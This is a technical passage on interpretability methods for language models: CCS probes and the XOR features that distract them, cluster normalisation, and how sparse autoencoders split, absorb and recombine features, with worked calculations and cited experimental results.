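| | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The label is correct when r and l agree, so its correctness is the negation of r⊕l. Both r⊕l and w⊕l are 1 for one text in each pair and 0 for the other, so a probe for either has zero loss. A probe for r or w alone gives both texts the same probability, so its loss is at least 0.2 per pair. A probe for l would also have zero loss, which is why the method first subtracts the averages.

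*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), the critique that led to the exchange between Marks and Shah, proves this for any true-or-false feature of the question. It also proves that any CCS probe can be turned into a probe for an arbitrary feature without changing the loss. The construction replaces p with 1 − p for both texts in a pair whenever the original probe's answer differs from the desired one. This doesn't change the first term of the loss or a corrected version of the second term that treats 0 and 1 alike. The theorems show that the loss can't distinguish truth from other features, but not that a linear probe can read those features or that training would find them.

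### The random-word experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice by adding "Banana" to a random half of the film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. They trained CCS probes on activations from DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, using 50 random starting points. The probes classified the reviews' sentiment well without the extra words, but with them accuracy fell to about 50%, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly. Two other unsupervised methods, one based on principal components and the other on clustering, also found the word.

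A linear probe can do this only if it can read w⊕l, so the experiment is further evidence that models make some useless XORs readable. Such XORs could still be faint despite this result, because CCS removes the basic features. The review and the random word are the same in both texts of a pair, so r and w cancel in the difference between the two activation vectors. Subtracting the averages removes l. Of these three features and their XORs with the label, only r⊕l and w⊕l are left. Even if every XOR is faint compared with the basic features, the useless w⊕l can be stronger than r⊕l, which is the one researchers want.

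In a second experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, on whether the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the label, rather than representing her beliefs. Such a match is again the negation of an XOR of two surface features.

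Probes trained with labels did well in all of these experiments. The random words and Alice's opinions were independent of sentiment, so the labelled datasets already varied the distracting feature in the way the derivation recommends. Shah concluded that, in practice, researchers should use linear probes with labels. This leaves open what to do when humans don't know the answers, which is the problem CCS was meant to solve.

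### Removing the unwanted XORs

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why CCS favours the most salient XOR. Let X and Y be the readings of the two texts in a pair along some direction. The subtraction of averages makes both average zero, so

variance of (X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the readings are far from zero, which corresponds to confident probabilities. The last term adds to the variance when the two readings have opposite signs, as the consistency condition requires. Directions along which the pairs differ strongly therefore tend to have a low loss.

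Their remedy is to cluster the pairs by the midpoint of their two activation vectors, then normalise the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster. If the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed", w is constant within each one. w⊕l then depends only on the label, so subtracting the cluster's average for each label removes it. The sentiment of the reviews still varies within each cluster, so r⊕l remains.

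They tested this on Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and compared CCS with a method that uses only the top principal component of the differences. The table gives the average accuracy on sentiment:

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalisation | Normalisation by cluster | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| random words | top principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
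| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | top principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Laurito and colleagues applied only the usual normalisation to the test texts, so the better probes could be used without knowing which cluster a new text belonged to. The improvement supports the XOR explanation, since the procedure removes effects that depend jointly on the cluster and the label. The support is indirect because Laurito and colleagues cited Marks for the assumption that the model had XOR directions and did not probe for them separately.

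The method assumes that the midpoint of a pair contains no information about the right answer. The midpoint does not contain r⊕l, because r⊕l is 1 for one text and 0 for the other. But the review appears in both texts, so a model that represents its sentiment directly would include r in the midpoint. If the algorithm then separated positive reviews from negative ones, the normalisation would erase the feature it is supposed to preserve. Laurito and colleagues say that the assumption seems to hold in practice but may need further study.

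They also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues. On three models, they could not reproduce the result of an experiment in which a character's opinion was only implied, and their CCS probes did well with either form of normalisation. Normalising by cluster made no difference when the prompt asked for the answers of a careful professor, because there was no distracting feature to remove. Cluster normalisation can remove XORs with irrelevant features, but it can't separate what a model knows from what a character in the text would say.

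### The same two measures in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record many neurons at once and train linear classifiers on the activity. They use one measure for how many distinctions a classifier can read and another for how well it transfers.

The four combinations of a and b can be split into two equal groups in three ways: by a, by b and by a⊕b. The eight combinations of three features have 35 such splits, or dichotomies. The average accuracy over all dichotomies measures how many distinctions are readable, including XORs. Cross-condition generalisation performance measures transfer. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates it with a classifier that learns to distinguish red triangles from red circles and is then tested on blue ones. This is the same as training a probe for a with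 b fixed, then testing it with b flipped.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2019), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and pre-frontal cortex*, presented a study of this question that they published in full in 2020. They found that both measures can be high in the same group of neurons. One might expect a trade-off, because four points arranged in a square give perfect transfer for a and b but make their XOR unreadable, while three equally strong directions make everything readable and destroy transfer. Our derivation shows why there is a middle way. If a and b each have strength 2, their XOR has strength 1 and the noise is 1, the accuracies are:

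| Feature | Trained on all four combinations | Trained with another feature fixed, tested with it flipped |
|---|---|---|
| a (b fixed) | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| b (a fixed) | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| a⊕b (a or b fixed) | 84.1% | 9.0% |

Probes can read all three features, but only a and b transfer, so the transfer test provides information that ordinary probe accuracy does not. If b is held fixed in training, a and a⊕b are indistinguishable, and flipping b at test time shows which of them the probe used more. Researchers could apply the same test to a language model when they have three readable features, each the XOR of the other two, and want to know which are more strongly represented.

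A score far below chance is also informative, as it was for negated statements. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, people chased prey in an on-screen game. A classifier learned from neural activity whether the player was on the left or the right. It scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the player was chasing and 0.32 on the position of the prey the player had not chosen, both far from chance. The researchers interpret the lower score as an inverted axis, which our formula gives when γ is larger than α.

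Learning can change which features transfer. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a task in which animals received a reward only when the XOR of two features was true. At first, the neurons encoded all the available variables. As the animals learned the task, the activity took up fewer dimensions, and classifiers for the XOR transferred much better. A useful XOR can therefore come to behave like a basic feature, as Shah expected for language models. The researchers noted that the neurons might instead have been signalling the expected reward or preparing a movement, and they ran a second experiment to separate these explanations.

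## What does a sparse dictionary do with XORs and other combinations?

Probes and transfer tests only cover features that researchers have already named and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns its own list of features from unlabelled activation vectors, so it might separate the basic features from the XORs without anyone knowing either in advance. Its training loss tends to leave out faint XORs, but the same loss also fills the list with other combinations, including some that the model never computed.

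### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Each entry is a latent. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the encoder subtracts a fixed vector b from x and takes the inner product of the result with a weight vector eᵢ for each latent. It then adds a constant cᵢ and applies a ReLU:

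fᵢ = ReLU(⟨eᵢ, x − b⟩ + cᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction dᵢ and adds everything up:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x has coordinates. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

over a large number of activation vectors. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the latents' values, and λ sets its weight. Every direction has length 1, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller.

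A common variant, TopK, needs no penalty because it keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero. The idea goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013).

The loss doesn't depend on the model's output, so Bricken and colleagues could later use a direction's effect on the output as a separate check on what they had found. For the same reason, training can't favour features the model uses over ones that can merely be read from its activations.

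### When an interaction gets its own latent

Suppose the dictionary already contains a and b, each with a direction of length 1, and the model adds a further perpendicular direction of size γ when both are true. If a new latent covers that direction with value v, its share of the loss on such a text is

(γ − v)² + λv

This loss is smallest at v = 0 if γ is at most λ/2, so an interaction that small never activates a latent of its own. If γ is larger, the loss is smallest at v = γ − λ/2, and the latent lowers it by (γ − λ/2)² on each text where a and b are both true. For γ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the best value of v is 0.15, and the loss falls from 0.04 to 0.0175.

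How much this matters to training depends on how often the interaction occurs. If a and b are independent and each is true with probability p, leaving out the interaction adds p²γ² to the average error, whereas leaving out a basic feature of size 1 adds p:

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| error from omitting a basic feature | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| error from omitting an interaction with γ = 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.01 |
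| ratio | 2,500 | 50 |

Researchers usually train SAEs on ordinary text, where most features are rare. Using a dictionary entry for a faint interaction then reduces the error far less than using it for any of thousands of basic features. In a balanced probing dataset such as Marks's, the same interaction is fifty times more prominent relative to its components.

The model might store the XOR itself along the extra direction, instead of the conjunction. The dictionary still doesn't need an XOR latent, because

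γ(a⊕b) = γa + γb − 2γab

The SAE can tilt the directions for a and b slightly towards the XOR direction, so that it needs a correction, of size 2γ, only for texts where both are true. With γ = 0.2, a text where only a is true then needs a single latent with a value of about 1.02. With a separate XOR latent, it would need two latents with values of 1 and 0.2. For rare features, tilting is sparser, and the directions for a and b then represent almost all of the XOR.

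A probe learns this mixture when b is constant in its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction loss can reliably separate two features that always occur together, and a and a⊕b always occur together as long as b is false. An SAE's varied training text helps, but for most pairs of rare features, the texts that could separate them are too few to matter.

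The loss therefore selects features by salience and frequency. It would probably exclude has_alice⊕has_not, which is faint and has no known use. It would be more likely to include has_not⊕label, which is both strong and useful, but only because of its strength. A faint feature would be left out even if the model depended on it.

### Why the loss favours combinations

The penalty also favors including combinations, even when the model has computed no interaction between the features. Without this effect, SAEs would partly meet Marks's demand.

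Take a and b with perpendicular directions of length 1 and nothing else. On a text where both are true, separate latents have values of 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ. A single merged latent pointing along the diagonal between them gives the same reconstruction with a value of √2, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The merged latent saves 0.59λ every time a and b occur together. We can compare this with the other possible uses of a new latent, again with λ = 0.1 and p = 0.01:

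| What the new latent covers | Average reduction in the loss per text |
|---|---|
| a missing basic feature of size 1 | 0.0090 |
| a and b together, with no interaction between them | 0.0000056 |
| an interaction of size 0.2 | 0.0000023 |

Adding a missing basic feature lowers the loss most, by a factor of about 1,600. Once the dictionary has all the basic features of that strength, merged latents lower it most. Merging two unrelated features lowers the loss more than recording a real but faint interaction does, so a latent for "a and b" is poor evidence that the model computed the conjunction.

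The SAE can compute it instead, because its encoder can apply the same ReLU(a + b − 1) as a neuron in the model. Similarly, ReLU(a − b) is active for "a without b" and ReLU(b − a) for "b without a". With these three latents, one is active for each combination except "neither":

| Latent | a | b | a⊕b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a without b | true | false | true |
| b without a | false | true | true |
| a and b | true | true | false |

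Each of the three features (a, b and a⊕b) is true for exactly two latents. A linear probe on the latents could read the XOR perfectly, even if no linear probe on the original activation vectors could. You can't tell from the list of latents that a and b are basic and a⊕b is not.

When the XOR is faint, the directions for "a without b" and "b without a" are perpendicular, and the direction for "a and b" lies at 45 degrees to both, which still identifies it as their sum. In the three-dimensional arrangement that Shah proposed, the XOR is as strong as its components, so all three directions are 60 degrees apart and the angles don't distinguish them.

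Merging also makes the dictionary grow quickly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, but a larger dictionary can have nine, such as "blue square", only one of which is active at a time. With ten attributes of three values each, there are 30 latents for the individual values and 59,049 for the full combinations. A model that stores only basic features can therefore produce exponentially many candidates, even without RAX.

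### Feature splitting

Dictionaries trained on language models do contain many such combinations. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the activations of a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The smallest SAE, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One was active mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more. The researchers called this division into more specific latents *feature splitting*.

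One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical prose. Bricken and colleagues considered two explanations. The sparsity penalty might favour a latent for each pair of word and context, because this is sparser than using separate latents for the word and the context. Or the model itself might represent the pairs, because this lets it predict the next word more sharply than adding the separate effects of "the" and "physics" would. They thought the second explanation was probably true to some extent.

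The calculation above shows that a latent for the pair can appear whether or not the activation vectors contain an interaction between the word and the subject. The finer latents promoted different next words. One for "the" in writing about machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in abstract algebra promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". This does not establish an interaction, because a model that simply added a boost for nouns to a boost for algebraic terms would also promote "quotient".

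### Feature absorption

Merging two independent features requires an extra latent, because the SAE still needs a separate latent for each in texts where only one is true. Merging them requires no extra latent if one implies the other. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show this in *A is for Absorption* with four artificial features whose directions were perpendicular unit vectors in 50 dimensions. One feature was true in 25% of cases and the other three in 5% each. When all four were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly.

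The researchers then changed one of the rarer features, b, so that it was true only when the common feature, a, was true. The latent for b now pointed along the sum of both features' directions, and the latent for a stayed at zero whenever b was true. This reconstructs every input exactly, while using one active latent instead of two when both features are true.

Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption*. They found the same pattern in Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it was silent on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" was active instead. Its direction aligned only about a fifth as closely as the first latent's with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. When they removed the part of the "short"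 latent that lay along that direction, the latent no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

The S latent that is inactive on "short" is literally an XOR latent. Whenever b implies a, a⊕b is true exactly when a is true and b is false. Here a is "the token starts with S" and b is "the token is 'short'", so the latent is active exactly when a⊕b is true. This XOR comes from the SAE's loss, and there is no evidence that the model computed it.

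Adjusting λ doesn't help. Absorption occurred in the experiment with artificial features even though λ was only 0.00003, because it leaves the reconstruction error at zero and so lowers the total loss under even the smallest penalty. A small λ also admits fainter interactions, since the threshold is λ/2. A larger λ excludes more of them, but merging then lowers the loss by more. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would not be enough to prevent it. No single latent matched an ordinary probe at identifying first letters.

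*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the same result for ideal dictionaries, in which the latent values are the best possible for each input rather than the output of an encoder. It proves that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when a particular other latent is also active. A dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" is therefore unstable, whatever the angle between their directions. It can become stable by splitting "dog" into breeds, or by silencing "dog" whenever "labrador" is active.

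Dorrell tested this on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found no violation among 14 million pairs of latents. He did find violations when he applied the same SAE to French and German Wikipedia or to computer code. For example, one latent was active on occasional French loan words in the SAE's training text. In French articles, it was active on so many words that it was active everywhere another latent, for words like "as", was active. So the way a dictionary divides up features depends on its training texts. Dorrell concludes that feature splitting is not evidence that networks lack general features such as "dog".

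### Does the growth level off?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that an SAE would find if its dictionary were large enough. If so, enlarging the dictionary should eventually stop yielding new features.

Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it increases the error, the smaller SAE already covered that information, so they swapped the overlapping latents instead. They did this through four doublings, from 768 to 12,288 latents, and found new information at each step. But many of the additional latents divided old information more finely, and some of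 these resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as a merged latent would.

SAEs also generally improve with more latents on the measures used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The same paper points out why this can't be the whole goal. With infinitely many latents, an SAE could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by having a latent for each and activating only one at a time, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

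Dorrell asks whether splitting continues without end and answers, "In short, yes". His argument generalises the one for "a and b". If a text activates two latents with different directions, one new latent pointing straight at the text's activation vector gives the same reconstruction with a lower loss. Splitting stops only when every ray of data (every direction from b in which some activation vector lies) has its own latent. In the notation used here, another latent can lower the loss as long as any reconstruction is off by more than λ/2, however rarely this happens. Frequency determines which combinations enter a dictionary of limited size, but in an unlimited one, even a combination that occurs once can have a latent.

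In one of Dorrell's simulations, the data formed a cross in two dimensions, and a dictionary with 30 latents used only four of them, one for each arm, so growth does level off in such a case. Balanced data on two features, like Marks's, would also have four rays, running from the centre of the square to its corners. One latent for each corner gives an average penalty of 0.71λ, compared with λ for separate latents for a and b. But if 10 of 1,000 features are active in each text, there are up to 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, so growth would stop only at a dictionary size far too large to train. No published measurement from 2026 appears to show that dictionaries for real language models have stopped growing.

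Part of the growth comes from multidimensional features rather than combinations of true-or-false ones. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. Two perpendicular latents and their opposites could reconstruct any point on it. But a point halfway between two of these latents needs a total value of √2 times its distance from the centre, whereas a latent pointing straight at it needs only that distance. Having many latents around the circle therefore lowers the loss, although there is only one feature. Engels and colleagues used this to find circular features by grouping latents with similar directions and looking for circles in the groups.

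### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If an SAE found the features a model really has, we would expect a second SAE trained on the same activations to find them too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) tested this on Pythia-160M with SAEs of 32,768 latents that differed only in their random starting weights. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. This share fell slowly as more SAEs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. SAEs with larger dictionaries agreed less.

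Merging is one possible explanation for the lower agreement between larger dictionaries. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally common and independent basic features. Two SAEs with 1,000 latents each could both find all of them. With 32,768 latents, each SAE would also have room for 31,768 merged pairs out of a possible 499,500. All these pairs lower the loss by the same amount, so chance would decide which ones entered each dictionary. The two SAEs would agree on every basic feature but share only about 6% of their merged pairs. Nobody has shown that this happened in Pythia.

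It also suggests that latents found by many SAEs are better candidates for basic features than latents found by only one. Bricken and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, between SAEs for two transformers with different random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE to the most similar latent in the other. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the transformers' own neurons. However, a strong and common conjunction would also recur, so agreement between SAEs can't rule out that a latent represents a combination.

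Some latents appear even when the model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Some latents were active on seemingly arbitrary selections from a context such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them. But many were active on single tokens, such as "file" or "nature", so features that depend on one token survived the shuffling, as they did in Marks's control. A clear latent for "Alice" would therefore show little about what the model had learned.

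### Taking combinations apart

The direction of a merged latent is close to the sum of the directions it combines, so researchers can try to split it back into those directions. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's dictionary directions d₁ to dₘ instead of on activation vectors. In the example of coloured shapes, the direction for "blue" is part of "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", so a sparse description of the nine merged directions would use the original six. For GPT-2, the meta-SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled the latents of smaller SAEs.

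This comes closer to what Marks asked for, since it distinguishes conjunctions from their components without labels, but it is less informative about interactions. If the merged direction consists of a, b and an interaction of size 0.2, the interaction accounts for only 2% of its squared length, and the meta-SAE could easily leave it out as error. Yet the interaction shows whether the model has computed anything new. A model that knows facts about Einstein must represent something beyond "famous German scientist", so a latent that splits neatly into parts may still correspond to a feature the model represents in its own right.

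Others have changed the training instead. Dorrell mentions nested dictionaries, known as Matryoshka SAEs, as a response to splitting and absorption. A small first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation vectors on its own, as does a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the groups.

The S latent shows why this should help. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is only in a later one. If the S latent doesn't fire on the word "short", the first group fails to reconstruct the "starts with S" part of the activation vector, and its squared error rises by 1 (if the direction has size 1). The merged latent still reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.59λ, or about 0.06 for λ = 0.1, so absorption across groups no longer lowers the total loss. Within a group, the loss favours merging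 as much as before.

Nesting would also put the latents in a rough order. The first group has few latents, so it should contain the features that reduce the error most, and faint interactions should come last, if at all. Researchers who searched the early groups first would have a good chance of finding mostly basic features. But the order again reflects salience and frequency, so a common combination could come before a rare basic feature.

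### Has anyone found XOR latents?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether SAEs learn latents for XORs of unrelated features, such as has_alice⊕has_not. The calculations suggest that an SAE trained on ordinary text would not learn one, because the XOR is weakly represented and the two features rarely occur together. An SAE trained on Marks's balanced texts would more likely learn one latent for each of the four combinations than a single latent for the XOR.

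Researchers could check this with the sparse probes that Chanin and colleagues used, which are limited to a few latents. If a probe needs only one latent to detect has_alice but two to detect the XOR, the dictionary has distinguished the basic feature from the derived one. If the probe needs two latents for each, the dictionary has divided the texts by combination and lost that distinction.

Such a test would need a control, because an SAE's encoder can create an XOR that the activation vectors don't contain. One control is to subtract from each activation vector, before training, the part that depends jointly on "Alice" and "not", so that the averages for the four combinations form an exact parallelogram. If the XOR is still just as easy to read from the latents of an SAE trained on these altered vectors, it comes from the SAE. Even a successful result would need careful interpretation,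 since Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that SAEs learn substantially wrong directions in simulations where the right ones are known. A missing XOR latent could mean that the model has no such direction, or that the SAE failed to find it.

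## Can dictionaries recover combinations they have not seen?

A dictionary with a latent for every combination of features soon becomes too large to train or inspect. The alternative is one latent for each basic feature. A thousand such latents can describe every possible set of active features, and researchers could calculate any XOR from them as needed. This would meet Marks's second demand, that methods keep working when the number of features grows exponentially. The approach depends on *compositional generalisation*, correct behaviour on combinations of features that did not occur together in training.

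*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) separates this problem into two parts. The decoder's part is easy because the decoder adds directions. If it has learned one direction for a and another for b, it can produce "a and b" without having seen them together. The harder part is finding the latent values that produced an activation vector containing a new combination.

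### A pair left out of training

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three features in two dimensions. We can reuse the triangle of arrows, with the first arrow twice as long:

a₁ = (2, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The features now have values z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at a time. The training texts contain features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3 together. We want a linear probe that detects when z₁ is above 0.5.

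The probe vector (0.5, 0.29) gives the reading

z₁ − 0.5z₃

Feature 2 has no effect on this reading, because the probe is perpendicular to a₂. Feature 3 lowers the reading, but in training it is active only when z₁ is 0, when the reading should be low anyway. The probe therefore classifies every training text correctly. But on a new text with z₁ = 0.7 and z₃ = 0.6, the reading is only 0.4, so the probe misses feature 1. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses half of the held-out texts in which z₁ is above 0.5, and its accuracy on the held-out pair is 75%.

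No other linear probe solves the problem, because the boundary bends. The points with z₁ = 0.5 form a plane in the space of feature values, but in the two-dimensional activation space they form two line segments that start at (1, 0). One runs parallel to a₂, for texts that also contain feature 2, and the other runs parallel to a₃. The segments meet at 120 degrees, so a straight line can follow only one of them, and the training texts show only the first.

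A ReLU latent for feature 1 has the same limitation. Wherever it is active, its value is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant. To be exact for both pairs, its weights would have to be perpendicular to both a₂ and a₃, which is impossible in two dimensions unless the weights are zero.

We can still recover the right values by looking for a sparse explanation. The activation vector of the new text is (1.1, −0.52). Features 1 and 3 produce it with the values 0.7 and 0.6. Features 1 and 2 would need z₂ = −0.6, and features 2 and 3 would need at least one negative value. Since negative values aren't allowed, features 1 and 3 are the only pair that works, and we can find them without having seen them together before. This is the idea behind compressed sensing, and it works in general if no two sparse sets of latent values give the same activation vector.

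### Solving the problem for each activation vector

An SAE's encoder computes the latent values in one step, with weights that training has fixed. Per-input inference has no such weights. It takes a dictionary d₁ to dₘ and, for each activation vector x, searches for the values h₁ to hₘ that minimise

½‖x − (h₁d₁ + … + hₘdₘ)‖² + λ(|h₁| + … + |hₘ|)

This is almost the same loss as for an SAE, but the latent values are now the only unknowns. Barin-Pacela and colleagues minimise it with FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which works as follows:

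1. Set all the latent values to zero.
2. Subtract the current reconstruction from x. Take the inner product of this remainder with each direction, and add a fraction η of the result to the value of the corresponding latent.
3. Move every value towards zero by ηλ. If a value would cross zero, set it to zero.
4. Extend the latest change slightly further in the same direction, then return to step 2.

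The fourth step only speeds up the search. The correction of errors happens in the second, as a small example shows. Suppose x equals d₁, and a second direction d₂ overlaps with d₁ by 0.6. With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, and without the fourth step, the values develop like this:

| Pass | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0 |
| limit | 0.90 | 0 |

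After the first pass, latent 2 appears active because of the overlap. As latent 1 accounts for more of x, less remains for latent 2, whose value returns to zero. The penalty keeps the final value of latent 1 at 0.9 instead of 1. None of these steps depends on which features occurred together in earlier texts, so the method treats a new combination like any other.

### Tests with known features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested both kinds of inference on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features whose true directions they knew. Whenever feature 1 was active in the training data, the other active features came from the first half of the list. In the test data, they came from the second half, which had appeared in training but never together with feature 1. The task was again to decide whether feature 1 was above 0.5, using a linear classifier on the latent values.

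With the true dictionary, FISTA reached about 97% accuracy on the held-out combinations at every size, and the values it recovered had a correlation of at least 0.83 with the true ones. The activation vectors therefore still contained the information, even though they encoded many more features than they had dimensions.

Researchers who study a language model don't have the true dictionary, so the experiment included a classical method that learns one. The method alternates between finding latent values with FISTA and adjusting the directions to reduce the reconstruction error. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% on the held-out combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activation vectors. At 10,000 features, the correlation with the true values fell to about 0.3. It fell equally for familiar and new combinations, so the drop came from failing to learn the directions rather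 than from the combinations being new.

SAEs did worse, and more data did not help them. In an experiment with 100 features in 47 dimensions, the alternating method's correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. SAEs with a ReLU or TopK encoder stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples. SAEs with a JumpReLU encoder, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero, got worse with more data.

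The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may not have been well tuned. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that these SAEs activated about 90% of their latents, although only 10 of 100 features were active. The researchers used a penalty weight of 0.0001, and a larger one might have produced sparser latents and better directions. This objection does not apply to TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents in advance.

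### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

Vompa attributes the failure of SAEs on new combinations to the encoder. A single linear step followed by a ReLU or TopK is subject to the same interference as a linear probe, so it can't separate features packed too tightly for a linear probe. He proposes an SAE that starts with a TopK estimate and then refines it. In each round, it computes the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, corrects all the latent values at once using a learned step size, and keeps the k largest.

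Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the main problem is the dictionary rather than the encoder. They kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with FISTA, which should have solved the problem if the single encoding step were its main cause. But the correlation with the true values remained between roughly 0.15 and 0.4, while the alternating method, which learned its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95. With 5,000 features, the SAEs' directions had an average cosine of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, which is too far off for any choice of latent values to compensate.

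TopK SAEs with 100 features were an exception that fit Vompa's account better. Their directions were nearly right, with an average cosine of 0.93, but only about half of the latents the encoder activated were correct. Using FISTA with the same dictionary gave a correlation of 0.87 on held-out combinations. It is unclear whether this holds at larger sizes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that TopK's advantage disappears, but one of their figure captions gives a cosine above 0.9 at every size. If the caption is right, the encoder is the bigger problem for these SAEs.

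Replacing the encoder after training also leaves open whether better inference during training would improve the dictionary. During training, the decoder adjusts its directions to fit whatever latent values the encoder produces, so a poor encoder can lead to a poor dictionary. The alternating method uses FISTA throughout training, and it learned good directions as long as the number of features was small. This suggests that better inference during training can help, as Vompa's design would require.

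A more powerful encoder does not by itself enable an SAE to recover unseen combinations. In the example with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to the SAE's encoder. The SAE then recovered the training pairs almost perfectly, but it represented every text from the held-out pair as one of the training pairs. Vompa's refinement is more constrained, because each correction comes from the dictionary, but he did not test it on held-out combinations.

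He compared it with an SAE based on matching pursuit. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced this SAE for hierarchical features. It selects the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with x, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. It has no separate encoder weights, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from training to handle a new combination.

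However, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, matching pursuit never revises an earlier value. Suppose x = d₁ + 0.5d₂ and the directions overlap by 0.6. The first step gives latent 1 the value 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3 instead of 1, and latent 2 then gets 0.32 instead of 0.5. Matching pursuit has selected the right latents but assigned them the wrong values. When many features overlap, such an error can also cause it to select the wrong latent at a later step.

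Vompa trained all three kinds of SAE on an image model, CLIP, and on the language model Qwen3-4B. The table shows how much each model's prediction loss rose when reconstructions replaced its activation vectors:

| Encoder | Rise in loss, CLIP | Rise in loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| refinement, 4 rounds | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| refinement, 16 rounds | 0.026 | 0.132 |
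| matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Refinement halved the damage for CLIP but did not help with Qwen, where 16 rounds gave worse results than no refinement. Vompa attributes this to a few latents in Qwen having very large values, which suits a method that subtracts the largest first.

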